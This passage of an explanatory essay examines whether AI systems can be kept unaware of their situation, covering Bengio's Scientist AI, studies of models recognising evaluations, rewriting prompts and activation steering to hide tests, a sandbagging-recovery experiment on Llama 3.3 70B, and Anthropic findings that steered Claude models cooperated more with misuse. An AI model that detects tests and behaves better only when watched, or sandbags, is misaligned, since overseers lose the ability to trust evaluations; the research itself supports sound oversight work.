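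To check agents, Scientist AI would also have to understand deception and what an agent could do with more power. It could probably answer Carlsmith's two test questions very well, but it would still lack strategic awareness under his definition because it would not use the answers to make plans.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, having other software carry out the answer, and putting the results into the next question. The system would then receive information about its own situation. Someone like Tomás could quickly write a program to do this, so the safety of the design depends partly on who has access to it.

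A hidden agent might also arise inside the system and work out its situation from details in the questions. Bengio and colleagues think this unlikely because the system gives longer theories a lower initial probability. Each extra bit needed to describe a theory halves that probability, so ten bits of hidden instructions would make it 1,024 times less probable. However, a theory could make up that deficit by predicting ten observations twice as well as its rivals. The argument therefore also depends on their claim that a hidden agenda would make predictions worse, and they say the threat needs more research.

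The 2025 paper is a research plan and does not report a working system. That June, Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea. The planned first step is to fine-tune an existing language model to estimate the risk of an agent's actions. This is much easier than training a Scientist AI from scratch, but the fine-tuned model would inherit whatever the existing model knows about itself. People would still have to run the experiments that even a finished Scientist AI suggested, so its developers would face the same commercial pressure towards agents as those of Byrnes's oracle.

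### Hiding the situation from an existing model

The easiest way to withhold self-knowledge from an existing model is to leave its name, the date or its purpose out of the prompt. This does no harm if the task is to prove a theorem. But Tomás's coding agent would not have found the answer without the date, because the clock error depended on it.

A developer running a safety test wants to hide that it is a test, but the prompt can reveal this in many small ways. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, traced which words led two of Microsoft's Phi-3 models to call a prompt a test. In the smaller model, 5% of the tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal, compared with about 45% in the larger one. The larger model therefore seemed to rely more on the prompt as a whole, which is harder to disguise.

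They then had a language model rewrite prompts to replace the suspicious words. They also tried activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. Researchers record the activity on two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether they come from a test. The difference in activity gives a direction, and adding or subtracting it pushes the model towards one side or the other. The table shows how often each method changed a model's verdict from test to real use, on 200 prompts that it had confidently called tests.

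| Model | Steering | Rewriting the prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 17.5% | 46.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.0% | 40.5% | 70.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 41.0% | 48.0% | 78.0% |
| Average of all six models | 27.0% | 48.2% | 70.6% |

Even with both methods, the models recognised almost three in ten of the tests. The models were small, with at most about 14 billion parameters, and Singh and Chaudhary expect rewriting to work less well on the largest models. The scores measure only what the models said about the prompts, not whether the models behaved differently or became worse at their work.

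A developer can also give the model false clues instead of removing real ones. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.3 70B using 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects such as biological weapons. They first told the model to sandbag, meaning to do badly on purpose, and its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then tried to recover the lost accuracy.

| What the researchers did | Share of lost accuracy recovered | Resulting accuracy |
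|---|---|---|
| Added a line suggesting real use | 83% | About 51% |
| Strengthened one of the model's internal features | At most 25% | At most about 26% |
| Steered along a direction that separates tests from real use | Under 5% | Under 18% |

One sentence of false context worked far better than either change to the model's internals. The steering results are also hard to interpret, because strengthening even a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered about 21% of the lost accuracy. Some of the gains may have come from disrupting the instruction to do badly rather than from changing what the model believed about its situation. This model was also told to sandbag, and one that chose to do so for its own reasons might be less likely to believe a reassuring sentence.

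Steering can also damage a model. In the experiments on Olmo and Qwen models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, strong steering sometimes made Qwen3-32B return empty answers. Steering models towards "test" made them mention tests more often, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Steering them the other way did not consistently reduce these mentions, because they were already rare.

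Anthropic has used steering to check whether its models behave well only because they suspect a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from this suspicion greatly reduced how often it mentioned being tested and sometimes increased its misbehaviour. In the later Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Other evaluations changed little. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 lists tests of deception, sycophancy and biology knowledge among those it ran with steering.

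The obvious explanation is that Opus 4.6 would help with misuse somewhat more readily in real use than ordinary tests suggest. Anthropic offers another explanation, that suspecting a trap may be part of how the model recognises a malicious request. If so, suppressing the suspicion makes the model less careful than it would be with a real criminal. thezvi thinks this should be fairly easy to test. One way would be to compare steered and unsteered copies on real misuse attempts that involved no evaluator.

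In the newer Claude Mythos Preview, steering again increased cooperation with misuse and had little effect on deception or power-seeking, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a web summary of Anthropic's results. The steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic says test awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour, though it considers the trend worth watching.

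Models may also be able to detect steering. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), researchers fine-tuned seven models to notice when someone was steering them. The best model detected up to 95.5% of cases involving concepts absent from its training, with no false alarms. A model that could do this might take steering as a sign that it is being tested. But detecting steering did not help the models resist it. On one set of factual questions, steering affected them 4 to 25 percentage points more than it did before the fine-tuning.

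### What memory and web access would restore

The proposals differ in how well they would keep working if someone gave the system the memory and web access people expect of an assistant.

| Proposal | What it hides | Work it still permits | What memory and web access would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-unaware oracle | Which thing in the world it is | Forecasts, research and designs that people carry out | Web access would describe it, and a record of its own answers could show that the description fits |
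| Scientist AI | Its earlier answers and its effect on the world | The same work, and checks on other AI systems | Memory would remove one of its main safeguards against becoming an agent |
| Prompt without name, date or purpose | Whatever the developer leaves out | Self-contained tasks | One search could restore most of it |
| False context | Whether this is a test | Mostly tests | Outside evidence could contradict it |
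| Activation steering | Nothing, though it weakens the model's use of what it knows | Tests, with some risk of damage | The model could gather more evidence, but the steering would continue |

Byrnes argued that no amount of third-person information adds up to a first-person point of view. That may be right for a system that only reads. But suppose Marta's assistant has recorded in its notes that it wrote to the Madrid office at 10:02 about moving the budget meeting. It then finds in a company log that an AI model sent that message at 10:02. Matching the two records is enough for it to see that the log is about the author of its notes, much as the amnesiac Brad Pitt could recognise himself by checking the newspaper's details against his own life.

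Memory is therefore a greater threat to these proposals than web access. A system that reads the whole internet but keeps no record of its actions has little to compare with what it reads. Most office work needs such a record, because an assistant that forgets which invitations it has sent will send them again.

### When to withhold it

Withholding therefore makes most sense in tests. A test is short, the developer controls what the model sees, and slightly worse performance does little harm because the result has no other use. The developer also wants to learn how the model behaves when it thinks its actions matter, and telling it that they don't would spoil the measurement. In ordinary work, the same measures take away information that helps the model do its job, and competitors who supply that information will have better products.

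Withholding a fact can still be useful in ordinary work. If Marta's company asks an AI to choose between two reports, one of which the AI wrote, the company may get a fairer verdict by not saying which. People use blind review for the same reason. But hiding one fact for one decision is far easier than keeping an assistant ignorant of its situation all year.

Some people object to deceiving an AI system about its situation, even in tests. If AI systems have interests, lying to them may wrong them. Anthropic says in its constitution for Claude that it cares about being honest with the model but has to weigh this against the need for artificial tests. Models may also prefer to know more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that when Mythos 5.1 was asked to choose among measures for its welfare, it most often gave priority to those that would keep it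 informed. But the model often notes that training may have shaped what it reports about itself, so its answers are weak evidence of what it wants.

The practical objection applies whether or not AI has interests. A model that learns its developers lie about tests has less reason to believe them when they tell the truth. Suppose the administrator warns Marta's assistant that someone really has broken into the company's systems. If the assistant is used to invented emergencies, it might assume this is another one and carry on. In OpenAI's comparison of tests with real Codex sessions, models already mistook some real work for a test.

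Developers can reduce this drawback by telling the model that it is sometimes tested but not when. Shops do the same when they tell staff that some customers are inspectors but not which ones, and Anthropic's constitution takes this approach with Claude. This gives the model a reason to behave the same way whether or not it is being tested. But it also ensures that the model knows people test it, and several of these proposals try to keep the model from applying that general fact to itself.
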